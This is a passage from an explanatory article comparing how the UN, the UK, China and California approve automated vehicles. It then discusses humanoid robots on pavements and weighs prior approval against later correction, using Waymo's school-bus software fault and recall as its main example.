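Most other countries require approval before a new model goes on the road. Many use type approval, in which a national authority approves a model before sale, and apply rules written by the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. The forum's Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers only Level 3 lane keeping. In January 2026 a working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it to the full forum for a vote in June. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, track and road tests, and monitoring in service. UN regulations take at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so this one could not have applied to any car by early December.

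The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than the average-driver benchmark in Waymo's crash statistics and close to the one Koopman proposes. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the transport secretary can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and planned small passenger pilots from spring 2026.

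China's industry ministry approves car models before sale. In November 2023, it and three other ministries launched a pilot scheme that requires Level 3 and 4 models to pass tests and a safety assessment before they can use designated roads. The ministry approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025. Mandatory national standards on cybersecurity, software updates and data recording have applied to new models since January 2026. GB/T 44721, which sets general technical requirements for automated driving, is only recommended.

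### Humanoids on the pavement

These regimes were designed for road vehicles, and several of their requirements, such as compliance with car brake standards, would make no sense for a machine with legs. They don't apply to a humanoid walking on a pavement, so the company that deploys it doesn't have to file a safety case with the DMV or report to NHTSA if it knocks someone down.

China comes closest to regulating humanoid robots on public streets, but its humanoid standards are voluntary, and Beijing's approval scheme covers performances, not deliveries. California's approach could be adapted to humanoids fairly easily, since a city could ask for a safety case, a staffed emergency line and reports of falls before allowing them on busy pavements.

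### Approval first or correction later

The case for prior approval is that fixing defects after release means using the public to find them. Waymo's software release with the school bus fault was in wide use for about nine weeks before every car received the hotfix. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove some 18 million miles in that time. Legal disputes can take even longer. Koopman told International Business Times that a "creative interpretation" of the standards could take regulators years to resolve while Tesla kept operating.

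Supporters of later correction reply that delay also leads to deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If a fleet that drove 4 million miles a week were as safe as Waymo's and replaced human driving mile for mile, a one-year delay would lead to about 650 more injury crashes. But a regulator can't assume that a newcomer is as safe as Waymo. If the newcomer's cars crashed twice as often as human drivers, a year on the road would add nearly 800 injury crashes.

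Marc Scribner, a policy analyst at the Reason Foundation, which favours light regulation, says nobody has agreed on a suitable performance standard for driverless vehicles or how to test it (Reason, *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks*, 2026). He considers safety cases a better fit for now. The lack of an agreed standard is a good argument against a rigid test, but not against requiring any evidence.

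A regulator that requires prior approval can also miss a known problem. On 21 November 2025 the California DMV let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and most of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). NHTSA had by then been investigating the school bus violations for five weeks, and Waymo decided on its recall 11 days after the DMV's approval. The DMV was still using its older rules, which did not include the new safety-case requirement.

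Prior approval protects better against a company that isn't ready, while the power to restrict a fleet quickly protects better against defects that appear later. California now has both, but neither reliably catches a bad software update before it reaches the street. A regulator could require companies to rerun a fixed set of tests before releasing any update that changes how the cars predict or plan. The tests would include scenarios with stopped school buses, closed lanes and hidden police officers. Waymo could run most of them in simulation, so this need not delay each update much.
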